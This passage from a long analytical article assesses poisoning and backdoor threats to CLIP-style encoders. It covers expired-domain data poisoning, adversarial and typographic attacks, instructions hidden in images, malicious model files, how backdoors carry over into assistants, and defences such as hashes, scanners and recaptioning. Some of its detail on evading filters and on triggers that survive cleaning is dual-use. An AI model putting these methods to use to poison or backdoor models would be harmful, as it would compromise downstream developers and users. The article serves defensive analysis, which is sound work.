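The delay is less of a burden than it seems, though, because the owner of a listed domain only has to keep it registered. Carlini and colleagues note that most web-scale datasets keep the same list of addresses long after publication, so the attacker doesn't have to start over. At 2023 prices, five years of waiting would cost about $300. An attacker can also pursue many targets at once, as the researchers did when they put twenty into a single training run.

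A simple attack also needs little testing. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes how attackers without access to the target model can develop their poison on a substitute, which works best when the substitute is about as complex as the target. This is a serious obstacle for methods that calculate pixel changes for a particular model, but pairing one photo with many captions about apples requires no such calculation. The attacker needs to know roughly how many copies to plant, and published experiments give a starting point.

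If the model is public, the attacker can also check whether the poisoning worked by downloading the checkpoint, showing it the chosen photo and seeing what label it returns. A patient attacker could plant images, test each new release and act only when one responds as intended. Testing removes much of the uncertainty about the result but doesn't shorten the wait. The delay therefore rules out attackers with a deadline, but not those who can wait years for an inexpensive attack that may work.

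### Easier ways to fool the same models

An attacker who only wants a model to make a mistake can often attack it after training. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reviewed 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in models that combine language with images, audio or video. Only 11 dealt with corrupting training. Another 20 dealt with making a model give wrong answers, 21 with getting around its safety rules and 14 with taking control of what it does. These counts reflect what researchers choose to study, which may differ from what criminals would choose to do, but they show that attackers have many alternatives to poisoning.

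The best-studied alternative to poisoning is to change an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the encoder's vector for the image moves towards a caption the attacker has picked. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find these changes with standard optimisation. An attacker without a copy can calculate them on a similar model and hope that they transfer, or send the target many versions of the image and use its outputs to refine them. Products that reuse a public encoder are easier to attack, because the attacker can download the same encoder and calculate the changes on it.

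Some of these methods do nearly the same job as a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe a universal patch, a single pattern designed to break the match between an image and its text. Both the patch and a backdoor require the attacker to alter the input, but the patch needs no access to training, so an attacker will often find it simpler.

Written words can be an even easier way to fool a model. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note that read "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. CLIP had learned from web pictures full of text, so the word in the picture strongly influenced the label it chose.

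Newer models that answer questions about images can also be made to follow commands that an attacker hides in an image, as if the user had typed them. A method called FigStep puts a reworded version of a forbidden request inside an image so that the typed text looks harmless. Li and colleagues also describe altered images that secretly make an AI agent leak its user's conversations.

Attackers can target the computer that runs a model instead of the model's behaviour. Many checkpoints use Python's "pickle" format, which stores the model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it. A malicious file can include extra instructions that run as soon as somebody loads it. The attacker could then steal passwords or take over the machine. Since 2024, security companies have found such files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though some may have been other researchers' tests.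 A newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers, so people who load only safetensors files avoid this attack.

The table compares these methods with poisoning.

| Method | What the attacker needs | When it pays off | Seen outside research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web images | Control of listed addresses, and for a backdoor also of later inputs | Months or years later, if ever | No confirmed attack |
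| Slightly altered image | A chance to submit the image, plus a similar model or many tries | At once | Evasion reported in industry, but the image cases may have been accidents |
| Written words | A pen or an image editor | At once | Known mainly from demonstrations |
| Instructions hidden in an image | A model that reads the image and follows text in it | When the model reads it | Known mainly from demonstrations |
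| Malicious code in a model file | An account on a sharing site and a victim who loads the file | When the victim loads it | Yes, on Hugging Face |

A text attack shows how large the difference in speed can be. When a chatbot looks things up before it answers, the pages it finds can mislead it. With a method called PoisonedRAG, five malicious documents per question were enough to succeed more than 90% of the time, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. The journalist who declared himself a champion hot-dog eater saw his claim in chatbot answers within a day.

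The last column of the table slightly weakens the sceptical argument. Malicious code is the only alternative listed with clear real-world cases, and most of the others have also stayed in the laboratory, as far as the public evidence shows. If a lack of incidents counts against poisoning, it also counts against altered images and hidden instructions. The sceptical argument is stronger on cost and speed, where poisoning is clearly worse than the alternatives for most purposes.

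Poisoning is less clearly the worse option when the attacker can't control the input. Every method in the table that works on a finished model requires the attacker to supply the image or file, but targeted poisoning doesn't. If a model has learned to classify a certain news photo as pornographic, its filter will block the photo whoever uploads it, with no further action by the attacker. An altered copy of the photo would affect only people who used that copy.

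Poisoning can also reach many models at once, because a swapped image on an expired domain goes to every team that later downloads the listed images. The researchers counted more than 800 such downloads in six months. By comparison, an image altered to fool one model may not work on another, and a malicious file harms only the people who load it. The existence of easier attacks is therefore a strong reason to doubt the threat from backdoors, which need access to the input anyway, but a much weaker reason to doubt the threat from targeted poisoning of pictures that other people will share.

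## The case that the danger lies in reused open models

Most teams that use an image-text encoder download one instead of training it themselves. The largest developers may guard their own training data well, but a handful of public CLIP-style checkpoints are built into other people's search tools, image generators, content filters and chat assistants. If one of these checkpoints was trained on poisoned data, the flaw could spread to everything built on it. Most downloads of a poisoned dataset probably lead to nothing, but the attacker would need only one that led to a popular checkpoint.

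Reused open models are a serious danger only if flaws in an encoder pass to the models built on it and attackers could reach the data used to train the popular encoders. The evidence that flaws pass on this way is fairly good. The second condition is more doubtful, because the most reused encoders were not trained on LAION's public lists.

### Which encoders people reuse

In late July 2026, Hugging Face's *clip vit base patch32* page showed 23.7 million downloads over the past month for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a mid-sized CLIP model. The larger ViT-L/14 had 6.4 million monthly downloads in late August. OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-L/14 describes it as a research output and lists any deployed use as out of scope, yet Stable Diffusion and many other products contain it.

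Google's SigLIP models work much like CLIP, except that training scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the whole batch. The *SigLIP 2 So400m* page recommends the model as the image encoder for larger vision-language models. LAION's checkpoints are the ones trained on the URL-index datasets in the poisoning studies. For example, LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* lists the English part of LAION-5B as the model's training data. The other LAION models in the table come from older and broader listings on Hugging Face.

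| Checkpoint | Training data | Downloads in a month | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's unpublished collection | 23.7 million | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's unpublished collection | 6.4 million | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Google SigLIP 2 So400m | WebLI, Google's unpublished collection | 802,000 | Google, August 2026 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B-en | 1.7 million | Hugging Face, 2025 |
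| LAION ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B-en | 408,000 | LAION, July 2026 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B-en | 398,000 | Hugging Face, April 2026 |
| LAION ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B-en | 70,500 | Hugging Face, April 2026 |

These counts are rough. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had 54.3 million downloads on Hugging Face in March 2025, 28.8 million in April 2026 and 6.4 million that August. Seven in eight users are unlikely to have given up the model in that time, so automated systems that fetch the file each time they start probably account for much of the change. The counts also miss a lot of use. Immich, an app for managing photo collections, runs its search on its own copies of such models, listed in its *CLIP* collection, and downloading a finished chat assistant doesn't count as downloading the encoder inside it.

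Even so, OpenAI's two models had more than ten times as many downloads as the four LAION models together. This matters because the cheap attack through expired domains needs a public list of addresses, and OpenAI never published one. Its model card describes a crawl of "a handful of websites" combined with existing image datasets. Google hasn't released WebLI either. An attacker could still have put images on the open web and hoped that a crawler would find them, but couldn't have bought a domain known to be in either collection.

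LAION's share is larger than the table suggests, though, because people also build new models from LAION's. FashionCLIP, a CLIP model adapted to clothing, had 2.44 million downloads in the April 2026 listing, and its current weights started from LAION's ViT-B/32. LAION's ViT-H/14 is used in image-generation software often enough that the company Superlinked has a help page, *clip-vit-h-14-laion2b-s32b-b79k.safetensors*, for people whose program reports the file missing.

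SigLIP has become a common starting point for open models that answer questions about images. In Gemma 3, from March 2025, Google used the same SigLIP encoder for three model sizes and kept its weights fixed during training. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, two Chinese model families from the same year, use SigLIP weights that were trained further. Some developers avoid this dependence, as Alibaba did by training the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL from scratch.

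Image generators mostly use the other half of CLIP, the text encoder, to process the user's prompt. Stable Diffusion XL uses two, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and LAION's ViT-bigG/14. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor that Black Forest Labs released in June 2025, still relied partly on OpenAI's encoder. But the company's FLUX.2, released that November, uses a language model from Mistral, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL. New image generators seem to be moving away from CLIP, although many people still run the older ones.

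### CLIP as a filter and as a curator

Some content filters are built on reused encoders. In the LAION-400M experiment, researchers fooled a copy of Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but the copy used a model they had trained themselves. The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion uses OpenAI's encoder. The result therefore shows what would happen if somebody rebuilt the filter on a poisoned LAION model, but not that anyone could have poisoned the existing filter.

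A filter is also a natural target for a backdoor. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to control the input, which is an obstacle with most systems. But someone uploading banned pictures already controls them, and could add a trigger that makes the filter classify them as landscapes.

Developers use other encoders to select training data for later models. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, describe a similar step in DataComp, a benchmark in which entrants compete to choose the best training data for a fixed model design. They start from 12.8 billion web pairs, and one baseline keeps the 30% with the highest CLIP match scores. A model trained on the benchmark's best-known selection, of about a billion pairs, reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points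 above OpenAI's CLIP. LAION's *OpenCLIP DataComp* collection offers several models trained on DataComp data, one of which had 39,200 monthly downloads in August 2026.

If the scoring model had a backdoor that linked a checkerboard patch to basketballs, an attacker could publish photos of dogs and teapots that carry the patch, with captions about basketball. A clean CLIP would give these pairs low scores and the filter would discard them, but the backdoored CLIP would score them as good matches and the filter would keep them. This would help plant the same backdoor in the next model trained on the filtered data. If the scoring model had instead been poisoned to misread a chosen photo, the filter could discard that photo when it appeared with its true caption. This is an inference from how the filters work, not an experimental result. The attacker would also first have to get a flaw into the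 scoring model, and the usual scoring models are OpenAI's.

Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that checks automatically collected images for poison before training begins. They tested versions of it on 176,200 images. The detector itself still depends on reused open models, because it processes each image with ImageBind, a pretrained model from Meta whose image encoder is a frozen copy of LAION's ViT-H/14.

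### Why a frozen encoder passes a backdoor on

Developers typically build an assistant that can discuss pictures by connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model. They train a small network to translate the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. Many freeze the encoder to save computing power and preserve what it has already learned.

Write *f* for the encoder and *g* for everything the developer adds, so that the system's answer to a picture *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). A backdoored encoder gives almost the same vectors to any picture with the trigger *t* as it gives to some picture *y* of the attacker's choosing:

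*f*(*x* + *t*) ≈ *f*(*y*)

It follows that *g*(*f*(*x* + *t*)) ≈ *g*(*f*(*y*)) for any *g*. The language model never receives the pixels, so a more capable one can't correct the mistake by checking the image, and it might well describe the wrong object more convincingly.

Unfreezing the encoder helps less than one might expect. A developer's ordinary photos don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't penalise the backdoor. If the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the network.

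The weak point of the argument is that a backdoor in CLIP may not fully carry over to assistants built on it. Poisoned captions act on the single vector that CLIP produces for the whole image, but assistants usually read a set of vectors for small patches of the image, taken from a layer before the last. A trigger that fully controls the final vector may only partly control the patch vectors. That could be why the backdoors of Carlini and Terzis sometimes failed when users trained their own classifier on the encoder's vectors, though nobody has confirmed it.

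Experiments on inheritance mostly support the argument, but they start with an attacker who edits the encoder directly. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text encoders, where the trigger is a word or phrase. In their example, the trigger makes the encoder return the vector for "cat" whatever the rest of the text says. An image generator that uses this encoder draws a cat, and an image search returns cats. When they loaded backdoored encoders into Stable Diffusion, the trigger produced pictures of the attacker's target. In one series of tests, the backdoor worked in at least 97.5% of attempts, even when the attacker had trained the encoder to avoid detection.

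The most direct test on assistants that include a language model comes from Zhaoyi Liu and Huan Zhang. In 2025 they altered image encoders so that adding a faint trigger pattern to any photo gave it the vectors of a chosen target image. They report that when the trigger was present, assistants built on those encoders described the target image more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that a language model doesn't filter out an encoder's backdoor. But Liu and Zhang optimised their trigger with full access to the encoder, which a person who swaps pictures on expired domains doesn't have.

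Developers who reuse an encoder already inherit a related weakness that nobody planted. Jain and colleagues note that images with tiny changes designed to fool an ordinary image classifier can also fool the encoder inside a multimodal assistant, which then passes faulty vectors to the language model.

### What further training removes

Developers often train a downloaded encoder on their own data, which might remove a backdoor by accident. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in pretrained CLIP models using 500,000 image-caption pairs, some of them poisoned. They then tried several ways of removing the backdoors and measured how much survived.

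They used four kinds of trigger: a visible square patch, faint noise over the whole image, a slight warping, and BadCLIP, a patch optimised specifically against CLIP. One treatment was ordinary further training on 100,000 clean pairs. Another, CleanCLIP, used the same amount of clean data but also trained each encoder to recognise altered versions of its own inputs, which is meant to weaken the link between trigger and caption. The table shows how often each trigger still worked in ViT-L/14.

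| Trigger | Before treatment | Ordinary further training | CleanCLIP | Subtraction, trigger known | Subtraction, trigger reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 99.9% | 58.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 15.3% |
| Faint noise | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 99.8% | 37.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BadCLIP patch | 100.0% | 93.3% | 73.6% | 0.1% | Not possible |
| Average accuracy on clean images | 74.8% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

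After ordinary training, the square patch still worked more than half the time, and BadCLIP worked almost as well as before. The training was more effective on the smaller ViT-B/32, where the square patch's success rate fell to 13.7%, but that model lost about ten points of accuracy, a loss few developers would accept. A developer who trains an inherited encoder a little further therefore can't assume that a backdoor is gone.

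The subtraction method in the table works by first making the backdoor stronger. Abdelraheem and colleagues trained the suspect model, with weights θ, on 1,500 examples that all contained the trigger, which gave new weights θ′. The difference θ′ − θ shows the direction in which the weights move as the model learns the backdoor more firmly. They then moved the original weights the opposite way:

θ_clean = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

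Here α sets the size of the step, and the team chose it by testing on separate images. The method works because the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities depend on largely separate directions in the weights, so removing the backdoor barely affects those abilities.

But it requires knowledge of the trigger. To avoid this requirement, the team used DECREE, an existing tool that looks for a small pattern which makes the vectors of many different images nearly identical. They then subtracted the reconstructed pattern, which worked well for two of the triggers and moderately for the square patch. DECREE could not find the BadCLIP patch at all. The BadCLIP backdoor had also survived ordinary cleaning best, so a skilled attacker would presumably choose it.

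Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, got weaker results from cleaning. They took a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs and trained it further on poisoned data until a patch made it label pictures as umbrellas 94.6% of the time. CleanCLIP brought this down to 17.0%, and their own method, using 250,000 clean pairs, brought it down to 13.9%.

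One defense compares the suspect model's output with that of a separate tool that finds and outlines objects. If CLIP labels a picture as an umbrella and the tool can't locate one, the picture may contain a trigger. In one test, this caught 87% of 1,000 patched images. But a defender needs some patched images to compare, and a buyer of finished weights has no reason to have any. An attacker whose trigger still works one time in seven can also upload more pictures.

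In the repair tests on large models, a team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model. Hossain and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on 3 million pairs, including 1,500 poisoned ones, and their method cut the square patch's attack success rate from 99.9% to 9.7%. It's unclear which case better resembles a model trained on billions of images with a few hundred poisoned ones among them. A backdoor learned along with everything else might be harder to separate out, or weaker to begin with.

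### Scanning a checkpoint before use

Detecting a bad encoder would be better than cleaning every one. Wang and colleagues built a scanner that works without the training data or knowledge of the trigger. In a backdoored text encoder, the trigger word draws most of the model's attention, and the vectors for all the words in the sentence become nearly identical. The scanner therefore searches for an artificial word that has this effect in the suspect model but not in a trusted one. The scan takes under six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

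In a test on 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones, the detector caught 89% of the backdoored models on average, and 92% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. For SigLIP, it raised no false alarms but missed about one backdoored model in five.

Those percentages come from a test in which half the models were backdoored, and the scanner would be less useful where backdoors are rare. For CLIP, the figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of clean models. If one shared model in a thousand had a backdoor, scanning them all would raise well over a hundred false alarms for each backdoored model it caught. The scanner would help someone check a single model from a suspicious source, but it would work poorly for screening every model on a site like Hugging Face.

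A bigger limitation is that the scanner needs a trusted model for comparison. The team used OpenAI's official CLIP, or an earlier model from the same family, and assumed it was clean. Without this comparison, the scanner detected nothing. It can therefore identify a tampered derivative of a famous checkpoint, but if that checkpoint was itself trained on poisoned data, the scanner has no clean model to compare it with. Wang and colleagues also found artificial inputs that made the official CLIP ignore the rest of a sentence, much as a trigger would, although they attribute this to ordinary weaknesses of the model. Similarly, a popular OpenCLIP model has an accidental image trigger.

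These tools also look for a trigger that works on almost any input. Targeted poisoning, the attack that has worked at the scale of LAION-400M, leaves no such trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the chosen photo would have to test the model on every picture that might matter. The scans that Hugging Face users see more often don't check for poisoning. Protect AI's *google / siglip-so400m-patch14-384* page rates a SigLIP checkpoint "Safe", but that scan checks the files for threats such as malicious code and doesn't test what the model has learned.

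### How long a planted flaw would last

A published checkpoint doesn't change unless its owner replaces it, and owners rarely do. The file history of OpenAI's *clip-vit-base-patch32* repository goes back almost five years and shows only small corrections since then to the settings and tokenizer. The history of Google's *siglip-so400m-patch14-384* also shows that the weights haven't been replaced since the first upload. If somebody had poisoned one of these models, every new download would still contain the flaw.

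The same permanence also protects the models from later attacks. A checkpoint trained in 2021 or 2022 could learn only from data that existed by then, so an attacker who buys expired domains in 2026 can affect only models trained afterwards.

The popular models were probably trained too early for anyone to have poisoned them deliberately. OpenAI dates its CLIP to January 2021, before Carlini and Terzis had published the first poisoning attack on models of this type. LAION released the list for LAION-5B in 2022, and its main checkpoints followed that year and in early 2023. The paper that explained how to buy a place in such datasets came out in February 2023. Someone could have thought of the idea sooner, but they would have had to do so within a few months and guess which training runs would matter.

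So the lasting danger, if it exists, lies mostly in future checkpoints, which would first have to attract users, and that is hard. Meta released MetaCLIP 2 in 2025, but by April 2026 no version in Hugging Face's listing had more than 48,000 monthly downloads, compared with 28.8 million for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. People tend to reuse old weights, which would make a bad checkpoint persist but also keeps new ones from spreading.

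Developers of multimodal assistants switch encoders more readily. SigLIP 2 appeared in February 2025 and was the starting point for Qwen3-VL before the end of that year. If a future encoder trained on a public list of web addresses became the standard for assistants, the reuse argument would be much stronger than it is for the models in use today.

### Poisoned by the web or by the uploader

Most of the high success rates above come from studies where the attacker controls the model. Abdelraheem and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to a pretrained model, trains a backdoor into it and publishes it for unsuspecting users. Wang and colleagues let the attacker change the training objective. Gupta and Passerone call this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, in which an honest team trains on bad data.

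Tampering with a model's weights is easier for an attacker than poisoning web data in nearly every respect. It takes one computer and a few days at most, the attacker can test the backdoor before release, and there is no need to wait for someone else to train a model. The near-perfect success rates of tampered encoders therefore can't serve as estimates for web-scale poisoning, though proponents of the reuse argument sometimes conflate the two attacks.

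The uploader would struggle to reach many users, because people who want CLIP mostly take it from OpenAI's own page. xaitalk's backup copy, *CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI)*, had 88 downloads in a month. A tampered copy would need to offer something the original doesn't, such as better results in a specialised field. This is plausible, since FashionCLIP, a version adapted by an outside team, has reached millions of downloads. But the uploader would have to build a useful model and a reputation, and would leave behind an account that investigators could trace.

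Of the two routes, only poisoned web data could put a flaw into a trusted organisation's official release. A content hash, the usual protection against tampering, would not detect it. *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, a re-upload for use with the Cuvis.AI software, comes with such a check. If the publisher's model was already poisoned, the check would show only that the copy matched it.

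### Who could recall a bad checkpoint

Nobody can withdraw a popular encoder completely. The publisher could delete or replace its own copy, and Hugging Face could remove the page. That would prevent some new downloads, but it wouldn't remove the copies already on users' machines, in mirrors or inside other models. Some people make mirrors specifically to keep a model available if the original is deleted. xaitalk's software tries the official source first and automatically switches to its own backup if that fails, so its users might not notice if OpenAI took the model down.

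There is also no full list of who would need a warning. Hugging Face shows which models derive from which others, but this relies largely on what uploaders declare, and commercial products don't appear. LAION faced a milder version of the problem after it removed links to suspected abuse images in 2024. It could publish a corrected dataset, but it couldn't change the models others had already trained on the old one.

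A published repair might work better than a recall. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed the weight change that removes a trigger from one backdoored CLIP model and subtracted it from models that had learned the same trigger from different image collections. The trigger's success rate fell from over 90% to between 0.02% and 5%. Accuracy usually fell by a few points, and by about twelve in the worst case. So if an investigator identified the trigger in a popular encoder, one team could compute the correction and others could apply it to their own versions. Those teams would still have to hear about the correction, and their versions would have to share the original's architecture and starting weights. For targeted poisoning, the investigator would first have to discover which photo the attacker had chosen.

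## Whether planted web data still reaches training sets

Before a web image reaches a training run, software downloads it, may compare it with a stored fingerprint, removes duplicates, and discards image-caption pairs that look mismatched or unsafe. Some teams then replace the original caption with one that a model has written. Most of these steps do little against an image that an attacker swapped in after the dataset's builders published its list of links, because the steps often use scores that the builders computed from the original image. The fingerprint check and the new caption would usually stop this attack. But the most popular download tool runs the check only if the user asks for it, and teams replace captions mainly to improve their models rather than to block attacks.

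### The lists people download

LAION no longer offers LAION-5B in its original form. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. On 19 December, LAION (2023) responded to press reports of the finding and withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. The stricter of its two versions also leaves out most pornography. Users must state their affiliation before they can get either version.

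LAION added no new links, so the cleaned list still contains only addresses from web archives that end in September 2022. Anyone who buys a domain that has lapsed since then can still control what is downloaded from it. The access form is a small obstacle, since an attacker could fill it in or find an old copy of the list.

Researchers have moved to the new version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) builds a set of 19 million images with structured captions from it. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also used it, because the original was gone, and checked whether each address still worked by requesting the file's header. An attacker's server would pass that check, which shows only that something is there.

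The other large open dataset is CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs behind the DataComp benchmark. Its builders worked much as LAION had, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025). They started from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, downloaded and filtered 16.8 billion images, and published only tables of addresses and captions. Hugging Face had by then counted 2.2 million downloads of DataComp's datasets, half a million of them in October 2024. These were downloads of all or part of the tables, and automated systems may have inflated the count, so it doesn't show how many people fetched the images.

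A crawl from this year is better evidence. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that by 3 April 2026 a team had processed 371.8 million of 940.9 million DataComp URLs with img2dataset, and the crawl continued after that. Most of the images lost after download were less than 256 pixels on their short side, a filter that an attacker can pass by serving a larger image. Unless the team checked hashes, anyone who had taken over one of those domains since 2022 could have supplied it with an image.

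Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 count of expired domains in full. The newest figures for particular datasets come from Carlini and colleagues, who added three 2023 collections to their study. Expired domains hosted between 0.09% and 0.24% of the data in these, less than in most of the older sets. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, a page for security testers, describes an informal recount from October 2023 that covered only 10,000 domains per dataset and still found control "within the grasp of many". The only figure for 2026 covers domains in general. Paganini (2026), in *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware*, reports that new owners register roughly 65,000 lapsed domains a day, according to the security company Infoblox.

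That is about 24 million domains a year. Many of the names that were for sale in 2022 probably have new owners by now, and others will have lapsed since. The old lists are unlikely to have become safer, but an attack today could cost more or less than $60.

Dead links also help the attacker slightly. If honest sites disappear while the attacker keeps paying for a domain, the attacker's share of the downloaded images goes up. If only 40% of the addresses on a list still work, attacker images that made up 0.01% of the list would make up 0.025% of the download.

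### The content hash and its price

A content hash would stop a swapped image with near certainty. The dataset's builder computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, for each original image and publishes it next to the image's URL. The user's software then hashes whatever file the URL now serves and discards it if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues recommended SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different image with the same hash.

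They wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now come with SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added an option to img2dataset that checks the hashes. Two old face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had already published hashes but had no official download tool. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes.

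The hash-checking option in img2dataset could easily go unused too. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the tool computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every file by default, but it compares that hash with a reference hash only if the user turns on a second option. The instructions recommend the comparison to people who "want to be extra safe" and warn that it rejects some images that are still good. There is no public count of how many users turn it on. DataComp's written instructions for participants don't mention it, so whether their downloads are checked depends on the download script's default settings.

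The reason to leave hash checking off is that it discards so much data. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites re-encode, resize and crop their images, and any such change alters the hash. Requiring a match would have discarded 1.8 million images, almost all of them presumably harmless, to guard against a handful of poisoned ones.

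LAION-400M changed in much less than five years. By August 2022, nine months after the first version the researchers compared, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed, according to a rougher test that compares CLIP vectors. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same objection to hashes for LAION-2B.

Documents that stay online are somewhat more likely than images to remain unchanged. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, researchers tried in August 2026 to download 10,000 PDF files from their original addresses. About 40% were still available, and 56% of those were identical to the archived copy, compared with 38% of the surviving images in Conceptual Captions.

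Losing data to an exact check matters less when the dataset is large. A million pairs is too few to train a good encoder. But if a third of CommonPool passed the check, more than 4 billion pairs would remain, and its users discard most of the pool anyway. Data loss, the usual reason for skipping the check, is therefore a weak one for a pool of that size.

CommonPool includes hashes, unlike the three newer datasets that Carlini and colleagues looked at (MMC4-FF, OBELISC and the text dataset RefinedWeb). *DataComp* (2023), published two months after the first version of their paper, lists a SHA-256 hash for each CommonPool image, described as a "Safeguard for data poisoning."

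Filtering with perceptual hashes instead of exact ones would keep more images, because perceptual hashes stay nearly the same when an image is resized or recompressed. COYO-700M includes them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a real defence.

Even an exact hash guarantees only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, in response to the poisoning study, for a list whose images it had collected earlier. If it worked from a fresh download, any image that somebody had swapped before then would have a valid hash. LAION's account also mentions MD5, an older function for which a person can prepare two different files with the same hash. Someone who planted the original file could exploit this, but a buyer of an expired domain couldn't,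 because somebody else made the original. Hashes also don't protect against a false image-text pair that was already on the web when the builders collected it.

LAION also matched the hashes against lists from child-protection organisations, which let it find the links it had to remove without opening any images.

### Filters that judge the old picture

Removing duplicates could seriously weaken a targeted attack. In the LAION-400M test, the researchers put the same photo at 1,000 addresses. If the model's trainers remove near-identical images after the download, perhaps only one copy remains, which is unlikely to have much effect. Such cleaning is practical. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses a version of LAION-400M that shrank to about 200 million pairs when researchers removed similar-looking images, and cites earlier work in which CLIP performed about as well when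 trained on it as on the full dataset.

The attacker could vary the copies only within limits, because they have to stay close to the target photo to change how the model interprets it. A filter that compares vectors checks for that closeness. Backdoor images evade such a filter more easily because they can be completely different apart from a small patch.

Not everyone removes duplicates. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence* cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, so a thousand copies of one photo would not have stood out there. CommonPool's builders removed duplicate entries early on and later removed images that also appear in the test sets they use to evaluate models. Neither step protects against someone copying a photo to a thousand addresses afterwards.

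DataComp's standard similarity filters cannot detect an image that was replaced after it was scored. They read CLIP scores from the downloaded table, and those scores were computed from the original images. One filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, another keeps pairs scoring above 0.25, and a third uses LAION's threshold of 0.28. If an attacker has replaced a picture of an apple with one of a lighthouse, the filter still uses the apple's score to decide whether to keep the lighthouse. The checks on image size and shape also use stored values.

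Because the scores are public, the attacker can look up which entries will survive filtering before buying a domain. DataComp also publishes its best-performing selection, DataComp-1B, as a list of 1.4 billion pairs, so the attacker can skip the lookup. The downloader doesn't score the new pictures, and a team that starts from DataComp's tables has little reason to, because the tables already include scores.

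A safety filter would also let the new file through, even if it examined it, because a picture of a lighthouse is harmless. But LAION's cleaning may have accidentally made one attack harder. The attack on Stable Diffusion's filter relied on addresses whose original images LAION had tagged as unsafe. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out all 176 million entries with an unsafe score above 0.45. An attacker would now have to find explicit captions attached to pictures that the classifier rated safe, and there should be far fewer of those.

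CommonPool's download script also blurs faces by default, using coordinates that the builders recorded from the original pictures. If somebody replaced a picture with a portrait, the script would blur the places where the old faces were, and the new face would probably stay sharp.

Deleting bad entries later has limited effect. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CommonPool, found that about 1% of the dataset's samples came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare labels as unsafe for work. These samples would be easy to remove from the list, but not from existing copies and models. When LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel called for models trained on the old one to be withdrawn, ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway ML took down one older version of Stable Diffusion that week,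 more than eight months after the original finding.

### Captions that a model writes

The attack through expired domains depends on pairing a new picture with the old caption. If the team that downloads the pictures has a model write a new caption for each one, a lighthouse placed under a caption about apples gets a caption about a lighthouse. Recaptioning also blocks backdoors that rely on the attacker's label. A dog with a checkerboard patch in the corner gets the caption "a dog in the snow", possibly with a mention of the patch, so the trained model never links the patch to the attacker's label.

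The 2026 crawl of DataComp addresses was used to build a dataset of this kind, with about 325.6 million captions. Its makers also had a model check the captions by answering yes to a question only if the image visibly supported it. This check should catch a caption that calls a lighthouse an apple, although it was meant to audit captions, not to find poison. *Re-LAION-Caption 19M* was also built for another purpose, to help image generators follow prompts more closely.

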